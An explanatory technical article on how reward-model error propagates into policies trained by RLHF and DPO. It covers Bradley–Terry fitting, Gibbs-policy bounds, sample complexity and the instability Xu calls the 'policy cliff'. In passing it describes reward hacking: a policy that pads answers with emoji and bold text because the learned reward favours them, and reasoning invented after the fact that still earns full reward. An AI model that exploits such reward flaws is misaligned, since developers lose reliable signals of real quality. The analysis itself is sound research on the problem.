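# How reward-model error affects policy quality in preference optimisation

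## What is a reward model, and how does a policy depend on it?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helps turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Part of its appeal is that people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an expert one.

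The reward model is the weak point because it is only an estimate. Developers care about a true reward, $r^*$, which nobody observes. They have only $\hat r$, which is fitted to a finite number of choices, and training favours whatever $\hat r$ scores highly, including responses that it scores highly by mistake. Theorists have proved upper bounds on the damage that a given amount of error in $\hat r$ can do to the trained model, and many of these bounds rely on a smoothness property called Lipschitz continuity. To understand them, readers need to know where $\hat r$ comes from, how the trained model depends on it, and what "error" and "damage" mean, because papers define both in several ways.

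Researchers in this field treat the language model as a *policy*, $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$.

### From pairs to a reward

Choices between responses are not numbers, so some assumption has to connect them to a reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the difference between the two rewards:

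$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. When two responses have equal rewards, people are equally likely to choose either one. They choose the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and about 88% of the time when they differ by 2. The assumption therefore also fixes the scale of the reward, because a given difference always corresponds to the same probability.

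Fitting is then ordinary statistics. Write $y_w$ for the response that won a comparison and $y_l$ for the one that lost. Developers choose the $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

In practice, $\hat r$ is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number. A widely used preference dataset from Anthropic contains 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two alternative responses and a label for the preferred one.

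### The penalised objective and its optimum

With $\hat r$ in hand, the obvious next step would be to train the policy to maximise it. That tends to go wrong, because the comparisons cover a tiny fraction of what a language model can write. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, give the example of a policy that fills its answers with bold words and emoji because the learned reward happens to favour them. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\rm ref}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. They maximise

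$$J_{\hat r}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\hat r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\rm ref})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $\beta > 0$ sets how strongly $\pi$ is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\rm ref}$.

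This problem has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. For any reward $r$, moving everything inside one expectation gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\rm ref}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is positive but does not sum to one over responses. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\rm ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into a proper probability distribution, $\pi_r$, and the right-hand side becomes

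$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_r) + \beta \log Z.$$

Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi_r$:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the *Gibbs policy*, named after the distribution of the same form in statistical physics, where $\beta$ would be a temperature. The formula gives the desired policy, $\pi^*$, when the reward is $r^*$, and the policy that training aims at, $\hat\pi$, when the reward is $\hat r$.

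The reward affects the trained policy only through $r/\beta$, inside an exponential, so small reward errors can have large effects. If two responses' rewards differ by 1, training multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward difference of 1 means that 73 people in 100 prefer the higher-reward response. If the two responses were equally likely before training, a policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$ would almost always choose that response over the other.

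The formula is exact only if the policy can represent any distribution and training reaches the optimum. Real networks have finite capacity and their training stops early, so a trained policy can differ from $\hat\pi$ for reasons unrelated to the reward model.

### A constant per prompt changes nothing

If $\hat r$ scores every response to a prompt exactly 100 points too high, the error does no harm. The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so the 100 cancels. In the Gibbs policy, the extra factor $e^{100/\beta}$ multiplies both the numerator and every term of $Z$, so it cancels there too. Rafailov and colleagues prove in two lemmas that the same holds for any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

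Preference data therefore cannot determine this constant, and the optimal policy does not depend on it. An analysis of reward error has to remove it first, or it will count harmless shifts as mistakes. One simple way is to subtract the average score for a prompt from each score for that prompt, as *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) does.

### Training on the pairs directly

The Gibbs formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

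$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is awkward to compute, since $Z$ is a sum over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone and so drops out of any comparison. Rafailov and colleagues used this to remove the separate reward model. In direct preference optimisation (DPO) they let the policy's own log-ratio stand in for the reward, so that each response gets the score

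$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\big).$$

They put this score into the Bradley–Terry loss and minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

over the parameters $\theta$ of the policy. Each training step raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. When they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the results against human-written summaries, DPO won about 61% of the comparisons. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for the two-stage procedure, won 57%.

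DPO is also subject to reward error. Its score $s_\theta$ is an *implicit reward*, and the trained policy is by construction the exact Gibbs policy for that reward. Any gap between a DPO policy and $\pi^*$ is therefore an error in the implicit reward, and the same formulas apply to it. However, DPO has no separate $\hat r$ that a developer could inspect before training on it.

### Lipschitz continuity

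A function $f$ is *Lipschitz continuous* if some fixed number $L$, its Lipschitz constant, satisfies

$$|f(a) - f(b)| \le L\,|a-b| \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

The slope of the logistic function, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, never exceeds 1/4, so changing a reward difference by 0.4 changes the predicted preference probability by at most 0.1.

The inputs and outputs of a Lipschitz function can be reward functions or policies, not just numbers, as long as a distance is defined for each. For example, the distance between two reward functions can be the largest gap between their scores, and the distance between two policies can be half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Calling a method "Lipschitz" is therefore not very informative without specifying which output depends smoothly on which input and how large $L$ is.

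### Three things that "robust to reward error" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for three different relations, and the proofs do not carry over from one to another for free.

In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) first trains a reward model and then uses its scores to weight the pairs in the DPO loss, giving more weight to close calls and less to easy ones. The paper's theorem shows that, for a fixed policy, the loss on each pair changes at most in proportion to the error in the reward model's parameters. Rho describes the procedure on this basis as "uniformly robust to reward estimation error". But training produces the policy that minimises the loss, and if the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, a small change in the loss can move that policy a long way. Ruling this out requires a further condition on the curvature of the loss.

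**From reward to policy.** This map takes a reward function to its optimal policy, and the question is how far $\hat\pi$ lies from $\pi^*$. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, finds that in reinforcement learning generally, the map can jump where two actions tie for best if there is no regularisation. Even where the map is smooth, a small difference between policies does not by itself limit the loss in expected reward. If $\hat\pi$ differs from $\pi^*$ on only one response in a hundred, but that response has a true reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the expected reward falls by 10. Bounding the loss therefore also requires a limit on how bad a response can be. Conversely, a policy can change completely without losing any expected reward, by swapping one response for another that is just as good.

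**From reward to performance.** This relation compares how well $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ perform under the true reward, which is what a developer ultimately cares about. In a recent example, Hamidieh and colleagues predict the outcome of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards, without any new training. The combination is the Gibbs policy for an approximate reward, and they ask how far its value under the new reward falls short of the best achievable. Their approximate reward does not come from preference data, but the mathematics is the same as for an estimated $\hat r$.

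### Measuring the error and the harm

The stricter measure of reward error is the *uniform error*, which is the largest error over all prompts and responses after subtracting the best constant $b(x)$ for each prompt.

$$\varepsilon = \min_b\,\sup_{x,y}\,\big|\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y) - b(x)\big|$$

The milder one is the *average error*, the mean of the squared difference over a stated distribution, usually the one the reward model's training data came from, again with the constant removed. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, note that even this error usually can't be observed directly, because the labels record choices rather than values of $r^*$.

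The average error and the uniform error can differ greatly. Suppose $\hat r$ is exactly right for one prompt except on a single response, which it overrates by 3 and which makes up one in a thousand of the responses in the data. The average error for that prompt is about 0.009, while the uniform error is 1.5. Whether this difference matters depends on how often the trained policy gives that response, and so on *coverage*, which is how well the data represent what the policy writes. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low error on its data but still yields a poor policy.

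Harm to the policy can also be measured in two ways. *Regularised regret* is how far $\hat\pi$ falls short of $\pi^*$ on the full objective, including the penalty, when the true reward replaces the estimate: $J_{r^*}(\pi^*) - J_{r^*}(\hat\pi)$. By the derivation of the Gibbs policy, this equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$ averaged over prompts, so it is never negative. Zhao and colleagues aim to minimise it, whereas earlier theorists had often ignored the penalty and studied the policy that maximises reward alone. *Raw-reward loss* is the difference in expected true reward, without the penalty: $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r^*]$. This is closer to what a user would notice, and in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the aim of RLHF as raising the expected true reward.

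Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which are equally likely under $\pi_{\rm ref}$ and have true rewards of 1 and 0. Let $\beta = 0.5$. One reward model estimates the reward gap between A and B as 0.5, and another estimates it as 1.5.

| Reward used in training | Probability of A | Uniform error | Average error | Raw-reward loss | Regularised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap, 1 | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
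| Estimated gap, 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.150 | 0.041 |
| Estimated gap, 1.5 | 0.953 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | −0.072 | 0.015 |

The two estimates are equally wrong by either measure of error. The estimate that understates the gap lowers true reward by 0.150, but in the regularised regret most of this loss is offset by the smaller penalty for staying closer to $\pi_{\rm ref}$. The estimate that overstates the gap produces a policy with *more* true reward than $\pi^*$, and its regret is positive only because the policy moves further from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ than the extra reward justifies. Most reward-model benchmarks report accuracy, the share of pairs ranked in the right order. Both estimates put A above B, so both would score 100%.

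## How much error do preference data leave in the reward model?

Even if people choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model describes and every choice is recorded correctly, a reward model trained on their choices will still contain errors, because each choice is partly random and developers collect only finitely many. More comparisons reduce the error, at a rate that depends heavily on which responses people compare.

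### The bound for a linear reward

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out the size of the error when the reward is linear in known features:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \langle \theta, \phi(x,y)\rangle.$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ holds one weight for each. In a language model, $\phi$ would usually be the output of the last hidden layer, and developers would train only the extra layer on top. The true reward has weights $\theta^*$. Feature vectors have Euclidean length at most $L$ and weight vectors at most $B$, so rewards lie between $-LB$ and $LB$, and two rewards differ by at most $G = 2LB$.

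A comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_{i,1}) - \phi(x_i,y_{i,0})$. Let $\hat\theta$ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \le \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}}.$$

$C$ is a fixed constant, and $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward gaps. (The lemma as printed has $LB$ in place of $G$, but the proof derives $2LB$.) Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The formula assumes that the matrix $\Sigma$, defined next, is invertible. If it is not, Zhu and colleagues add a small $\lambda$ to its diagonal, which adds $\lambda B^2$ under the square root.

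The norm on the left is less forbidding than it looks. With $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$, it works out as

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \langle \hat\theta - \theta^*, z_i\rangle^2,$$

which is the mean squared error in the reward gap over the pairs that people actually compared. The bound therefore limits a kind of average error, not the uniform error.

The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in the labels. Let $\Delta = \hat\theta - \theta^*$. The average loss at $\hat\theta$ exceeds its linear approximation around $\theta^*$ by at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$, because its second derivative is an average of the matrices $z_i z_i^\top$, each multiplied by a slope of at least $\gamma$. Label noise gives the loss a nonzero gradient at $\theta^*$, which moves the minimum away from $\theta^*$. This gradient is an average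 of $n$ independent terms with mean zero, and over $d$ dimensions its size is at most about $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/n}$. Because $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ is at most the size of this gradient times $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$. Dividing both by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ gives the bound.

The bound depends heavily on the constant $1/\gamma$. With $d = 4{,}000$, $\delta = 0.01$, $C = 1$ and 170,000 comparisons, the size of the Anthropic dataset, the square root is about 0.15. If no two rewards differ by more than 2, $1/\gamma$ is 9.5 and the bound is 1.5. If they can differ by 5, $1/\gamma$ is 150 and the bound is 23, which is useless because the error in a gap cannot exceed 10.

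### Directions that the data never test

Suppose one feature records whether a response is in French, and both responses in every pair are in the same language. Every $z_i$ has a zero in that position. The weight on French therefore has no effect on the likelihood, so the fitted weight can take any value up to the limit $B$, and an error in it does not change the norm. The same holds for any combination of features on which the compared responses never differ.

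Rarely tested directions are nearly as bad. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses whose true rewards are −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. People compare the first with the second $n-1$ times, and the second with the third once. One of the weights, whose true value is −1, depends entirely on that single comparison. The worse response wins it about 27% of the time, and maximum likelihood then pushes the weight as high as the limit allows, to roughly 1.4. With 10,000 comparisons, this error of 2.4 contributes only 0.024 to the norm. Yet a policy that picks the top-scoring response now picks the first or second instead of the fourth, and loses at least 1 point of true reward. The expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ is. Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated rewards of responses that the data barely cover.

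### Where the exponential comes from

The factor $1/\gamma$ grows like $e^G$ because the logistic curve flattens. Preferences of 99% and 99.9% differ by less than one percentage point, but they correspond to reward gaps of 4.6 and 6.9. If one pair is compared 100 times, the same response wins every comparison 37% of the time in the first case and 90% of the time in the second, so even 100 labels can leave a developer unsure which gap is right. The last column below gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate a single pair's reward gap with a standard error of 0.1.

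| Share preferring the first response | Reward gap | Slope of the curve | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.09 | 1,100 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.0099 | 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.0010 | 100,100 |

The bound is more pessimistic than this table because the number of comparisons it requires grows as $1/\gamma^2$, whereas the last column grows only as one over the slope. The proof combines the flattest part of the curve with the noisiest possible labels, but no single comparison has both. Standard large-sample theory improves the factor $1/\gamma$ in the error bound to $1/\sqrt\gamma$. For $d = 4{,}000$, gaps of up to 5 and a target error of 0.1, that reduces the requirement from about 9 billion comparisons to about 60 million. Both figures also treat every pair as if it had the largest possible gap, whereas real datasets contain many pairs with small gaps.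 Even with these corrections, the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the size of any gap that people judge by direct comparison.

A large reward gap between two responses takes fewer comparisons to measure if responses of intermediate quality are available. Measuring a gap of 10 directly, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about 2.2 million comparisons. Dividing it into ten steps of 1 and adding up the estimates takes about 51,000 in total for the same standard error.

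Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use a similar idea in online training, where developers repeatedly sample responses from the current policy, collect labels and retrain. Several existing methods take the second response in each pair from $\pi_{\rm ref}$ or another separate policy. Once the current policy has improved, its responses beat a weak response almost every time, even if they are not the best available. For instance, responses with rewards of 5 and 6 beat a response with reward 0 in 99.3% and 99.8% of comparisons, so these comparisons barely show which of the two is better. When the two are compared directly, the response with reward 6 wins 73% of the time.

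SE-POPO periodically replaces the rival with the latest trained policy. It also steers exploration towards responses that might beat the rival, rather than those that might have a high reward. The number of comparisons needed then grows only polynomially with the reward range. The key lemma is that if a response is at most 1 point better than its rival, its shortfall from the best response is at most 20 times the reward range, multiplied by how much more likely the best response is to beat that rival. The algorithm guarantees a good policy, but $\hat r$ may still give poor responses rewards that are far from their true values.

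### Strong preferences and the pairs that nobody compared

A weak common rival causes a further problem when the reward model has to rank responses that nobody has compared directly. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied it with three options. Call them A, B and C, and suppose that the data compare A with C and B with C, but never A with B. Under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gaps add up, so the two known preferences fix the third:

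$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{(1-p)(1-q)}{p\,q}}, \qquad p = P(A \succ C),\quad q = P(C \succ B).$$

In their example, 99% of people prefer A to C and 98% prefer B to C, so $q$ is 0.02. Two training runs on these data might produce slightly different values of $p$, each about one percentage point from the true value.

| Learned preference for A over C | Gap between A and C | Implied gap between A and B | Implied preference for A over B |
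|---|---|---|---|
| 98.01% | 3.90 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 99% (the data) | 4.60 | 0.70 | 67% |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 5.32 | 99.5% |

One model gives A and B equal chances of being better, and the other gives A a 99.5% chance. (The paper prints 96%, but its formula gives 99.5%.) Differentiating the formula shows that, at the values in the data, a small change in $p$ changes the implied preference by about 22 times as much. Two reward models that agree closely on the training set can therefore disagree strongly elsewhere.

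How common such cases are depends on the data. Xu and Kankanhalli calculate the area of the region where the multiplier exceeds a given $M$, among all possible values of $p$ and $q$. By their formula, it is about 7% of the square for $M = 2$ and 0.3% for $M = 10$. Such cases can be more common in preference data than these areas suggest, because the region lies in the corners where both preferences are nearly certain, and comparisons between good answers and plainly bad ones fall there.

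Asking people to rank several responses at once may help. The usual model for rankings is Plackett–Luce, in which people pick the best response with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, then the best of the remainder, and so on. With two responses it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that the model's sensitive region is smaller for rankings of three or more responses than for pairs, and that it shrinks as rankings get longer. Part of this advantage may come from how sensitivity is measured, since the probability of one complete ranking is already small and so has less room to change. Zhu and colleagues' bound for rankings of $K$ responses still contains an exponential, with $\gamma$ becoming $e^{-4LB}$. They also show that, with enough data, fitting the whole ranking is more efficient than splitting it into pairs, which is what OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

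Xu and Kankanhalli tested whether trained language models behave this way by using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of examples, and the researchers varied how often the second beat the third from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. No example compared the first with the third. The model's learned preferences did swing from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the data, which supports the general worry. The experiment supports the formula less well, because some of the swings occurred where it predicts little sensitivity. The researchers tentatively attributed these swings to the model's existing biases and to difficulties in optimisation.

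Xu and Kankanhalli conclude that developers must either accept some fragility or weaken the strongest preferences. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that clear preferences are good for training. They assume that on most prompts, the best response beats each alternative with a probability well above one half. For a policy that always picks the response the reward model scores highest, they bound the loss in true reward by a power of the mean squared reward error. The exponent is 1/3 without the assumption and approaches 1 as preferences become clearer. Ignoring constants, a mean squared error of 0.01 allows a loss of about 0.22 when the exponent is 1/3, and 0.01 when it is 1.

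The two results are compatible. Picking the best response requires only the right order, so a wide reward gap between the top two responses leaves room for error. But Luo and colleagues' bound takes the reward error as given, and strong preferences make that error harder to reduce. Their analysis of the fit uses the smallest curvature of the log-likelihood over the reward range. Under Bradley–Terry, this curvature is exponentially small, as is $\gamma$.

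### Rewards that are not linear

Developers usually train more of the network than its last layer, so the reward is not linear in the trained weights. Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to this case by assuming that the reward is Lipschitz in the weights and has bounded second derivatives. The second assumption adds a term to the bound that does not shrink as $n$ grows, so even unlimited data would not guarantee the right weights.

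Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) removed that term in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The earlier proof bounded a quantity involving label noise by a constant, and they showed that most of that quantity averages out. Their bound shrinks to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt n$, provided that the second derivatives are Lipschitz, the weights are not too large and $n$ is big enough. The smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, now defined with the gradient of each reward gap in place of $z_i$, must also be positive, which means that the comparisons must test every direction in weight space at least a little. If that eigenvalue is zero, the bound gives no guarantee, as they acknowledge.

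For a full-sized reward model, the smallest eigenvalue will be zero. A matrix built from $n$ comparisons has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues, so a model with a billion trainable weights would need at least a billion comparisons to make them all non-zero. Even that would not be enough for a standard transformer, the kind of network behind language models, because doubling the query weights in an attention layer and halving the key weights leaves every output unchanged. No comparison can detect such an error in the weights. The error is harmless, but it makes a bound on the weights unsuitable for large networks.

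Bounds on the reward function itself avoid this problem but have others. Luo and colleagues split the error of a deep network into a part due to limited data and a part due to the network's inability to represent $r^*$ exactly. If $r^*$ has smoothness $s$ (roughly, $s = 1$ means Lipschitz) and its input has dimension $d$, their bound on the squared error shrinks as $n^{-s/(d+2s)}$. With $s = 1$ and only ten input dimensions, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data. For inputs as complex as text, assuming only smoothness gives a very weak bound.

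Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, analyse a two-layer network and similarly split the error bound into two terms. The first falls with the square root of the number of comparisons, and the second, an approximation error, falls as the network gets wider. The constant in the first term is again exponential in the range of rewards the network can express, and their limit on that range grows with the square root of the width. Widening the network therefore reduces the approximation term but increases the first term.

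### Choosing which pairs to compare

The linear bound is more useful as a guide to collecting data. For any pair of responses with feature difference $z$, labelled or not, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\langle\hat\theta - \theta^*, z\rangle| \le \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_\Sigma\,\|z\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

Developers can compute the last factor before anyone labels the pair. It is large when the responses differ in ways that earlier pairs did not. In the four-response example, it equals $\sqrt n$ for the pair that people compared only once. This cancels the $1/\sqrt n$ in the bound, which is why more data did not help. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people about the pair for which this factor is largest. The conference version of their paper links this to G-optimal design, a standard statistical method for choosing experiments to keep the largest prediction error small.

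The *Tighter Bound* paper applies a related rule to nonlinear rewards by choosing the data that most increase the smallest eigenvalue. Its test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and a reward network with 84 weights. After 100 comparisons, the network ranked 73% of pairs correctly. Adding 50 randomly chosen trajectories raised this to 77%, while adding 50 chosen by the rule raised it to 96%. However, the eigenvalue condition is achievable with 84 weights and 100 comparisons, but not for a language model.

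Du and colleagues recommend collecting labels where the policy is likely to go and past data are thin. Their algorithm always has people compare the new behaviour with that of a fixed baseline policy, which makes $\Sigma$ easier to control. SE-POPO was designed to avoid always comparing against a fixed baseline. The two approaches disagree because $\Sigma$ counts each pair by how much its features differ and ignores how predictable the winner is. Multiplying each $z_i z_i^\top$ by the slope of the logistic curve at the estimated reward gap, as the second derivative of the loss does, corrects for this. A pair whose features differ twice as much as another's, but whose reward gap is 5 instead of 1, then counts for less than a seventh as much.

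## Can a small reward error change the policy completely?

Some error remains in $\hat r$ however many comparisons developers collect. If a policy always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, a tiny error can make it switch entirely to another response. A KL penalty prevents such jumps, but it works less well the larger the error is relative to $\beta$.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu analyses this question for reinforcement learning in general, where a policy makes a sequence of choices and may receive a reward after each one. At each step, a language model chooses the next token (a word or part of a word) based on the prompt and the text so far. A reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1.

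### Values change smoothly, but choices jump

The *optimal action value* is the total discounted reward from taking an action and then choosing as well as possible afterwards. Suppose that the reward changes by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, and let $D$ be the largest resulting change in any optimal action value. The immediate reward contributes at most $\varepsilon$ to $D$. The best continuation starts one step later, so it contributes at most $\gamma D$. Hence $D \le \varepsilon + \gamma D$, which gives

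$$D \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Optimal action values are Lipschitz in the reward, with constant $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step can change a value by as much as 1. Reward models for language usually score only the finished response. If we treat the whole response as a single action, $\gamma$ is 0 and the constant is 1.

The choice of the best action is less stable. Xu proves that it is continuous in the reward if the best action is unique for that reward and for all rewards close to it, but discontinuous when two actions tie for best. To prove the discontinuity, Xu adds a small $\delta$ to the value of only one tied action, which makes it the single best action, and then solves for the reward that would produce these new values. That reward differs from the original by at most $(1+\gamma)\delta$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, an arbitrarily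 small change in reward can determine which of the tied actions is chosen.

A small reward error can still change the policy greatly if the policy chooses at random among tied actions. Suppose ten actions tie and the policy gives each a probability of 0.1. Adding an arbitrarily small amount to one action's reward raises that action's probability to 1. The total variation distance between the two policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, is then 0.9.

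Xu argues that ties in reward are common in language. A reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise gives the same score to every derivation that reaches the answer, whether it is concise, rambling or invented after the fact. Developers can make use of this sensitivity to small reward differences. One training method that Xu discusses deducts 0.0003 for each token the model's reasoning is over or under a requested length. Missing by 100 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.03, while a correct answer earns 1, yet the models learned to keep close to the requested length.

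### How a penalty smooths the choice

Xu proves that the jumps disappear if training also rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With a weight of $\alpha > 0$ on entropy, called the temperature, the total variation distance between the optimal policies for two rewards is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\gamma)}\,\sup|\hat r - r^*|$$

for each choice of action.

The same reasoning works for the KL penalty, because the reference policy enters the Gibbs formula in the same way whichever reward is used. Take the whole response as one action, and let $\Delta = \hat r - r^*$ with the best constant for the prompt removed, so that $|\Delta| \le \varepsilon$. Now move gradually from the true reward to the estimate by setting $r_t = r^* + t\Delta$ and letting $t$ run from 0 to 1. Differentiating the Gibbs policy $\pi_t$ for this reward gives

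$$\frac{d\pi_t(y)}{dt} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\pi_t(y)\,\big(\Delta(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta]\big).$$

A response gains probability if $\hat r$ overrates it by more than the average. In total variation, the policy moves at a speed of at most half the sum of the absolute values of these rates, which is

$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\big|\Delta - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[\Delta]\big|.$$

The expectation is a mean absolute deviation, which never exceeds the standard deviation. Since $\Delta$ lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, its standard deviation is at most $\varepsilon$. The policy therefore moves at a speed of at most $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ throughout, and

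$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

Suppose responses A and B are equally good and equally likely under $\pi_{\rm ref}$, but $\hat r$ overrates A by 0.01 and underrates B by 0.01. The correct policy gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of A under $\hat r$ | Change | Bound $\varepsilon/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
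| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.5 |
| $\beta = 0.001$ | 0.999999998 | 0.500 | 5 |
| Greedy, no penalty | 1 | 0.5 | none |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the bound is almost exact. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is useless, because it exceeds 1 and total variation never can. The policy then behaves almost exactly like the greedy one. The map from reward to policy is still Lipschitz at this $\beta$, but its constant is 500.

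An error of 0.01 is also optimistic. A reward model $\hat r$ with a uniform error of 0.25 can misjudge a preference probability by about 12 percentage points, which does not make it a bad model. But at $\beta = 0.1$, the default in DPO, the bound is 1.25. The exact worst case over all reference policies is $\tanh(\varepsilon/2\beta)$, which is 0.85 here, so the policy can still change almost completely.

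The ratio $\varepsilon/\beta$ also limits how much more likely a rare response can become. If the reward error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every response, it changes the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that factor is 1.22 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.001$ it is about 485 million, enough to raise a response's probability from one in a million to 99.8%.

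Other penalties smooth the policy too. Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, study two-level problems, where an outer step adjusts the reward and an inner step trains a policy on it. They show that RLHF has this form if people compare responses from the current policy, and that a single-step version with a KL penalty closely resembles DPO. To adjust the reward by gradient descent, the outer step needs the derivative of the best achievable value with respect to the reward, and ties between policies at the inner level can make this derivative undefined. They prove that any *strongly convex* penalty, one whose curvature stays above a fixed positive level, makes the optimal policy unique.

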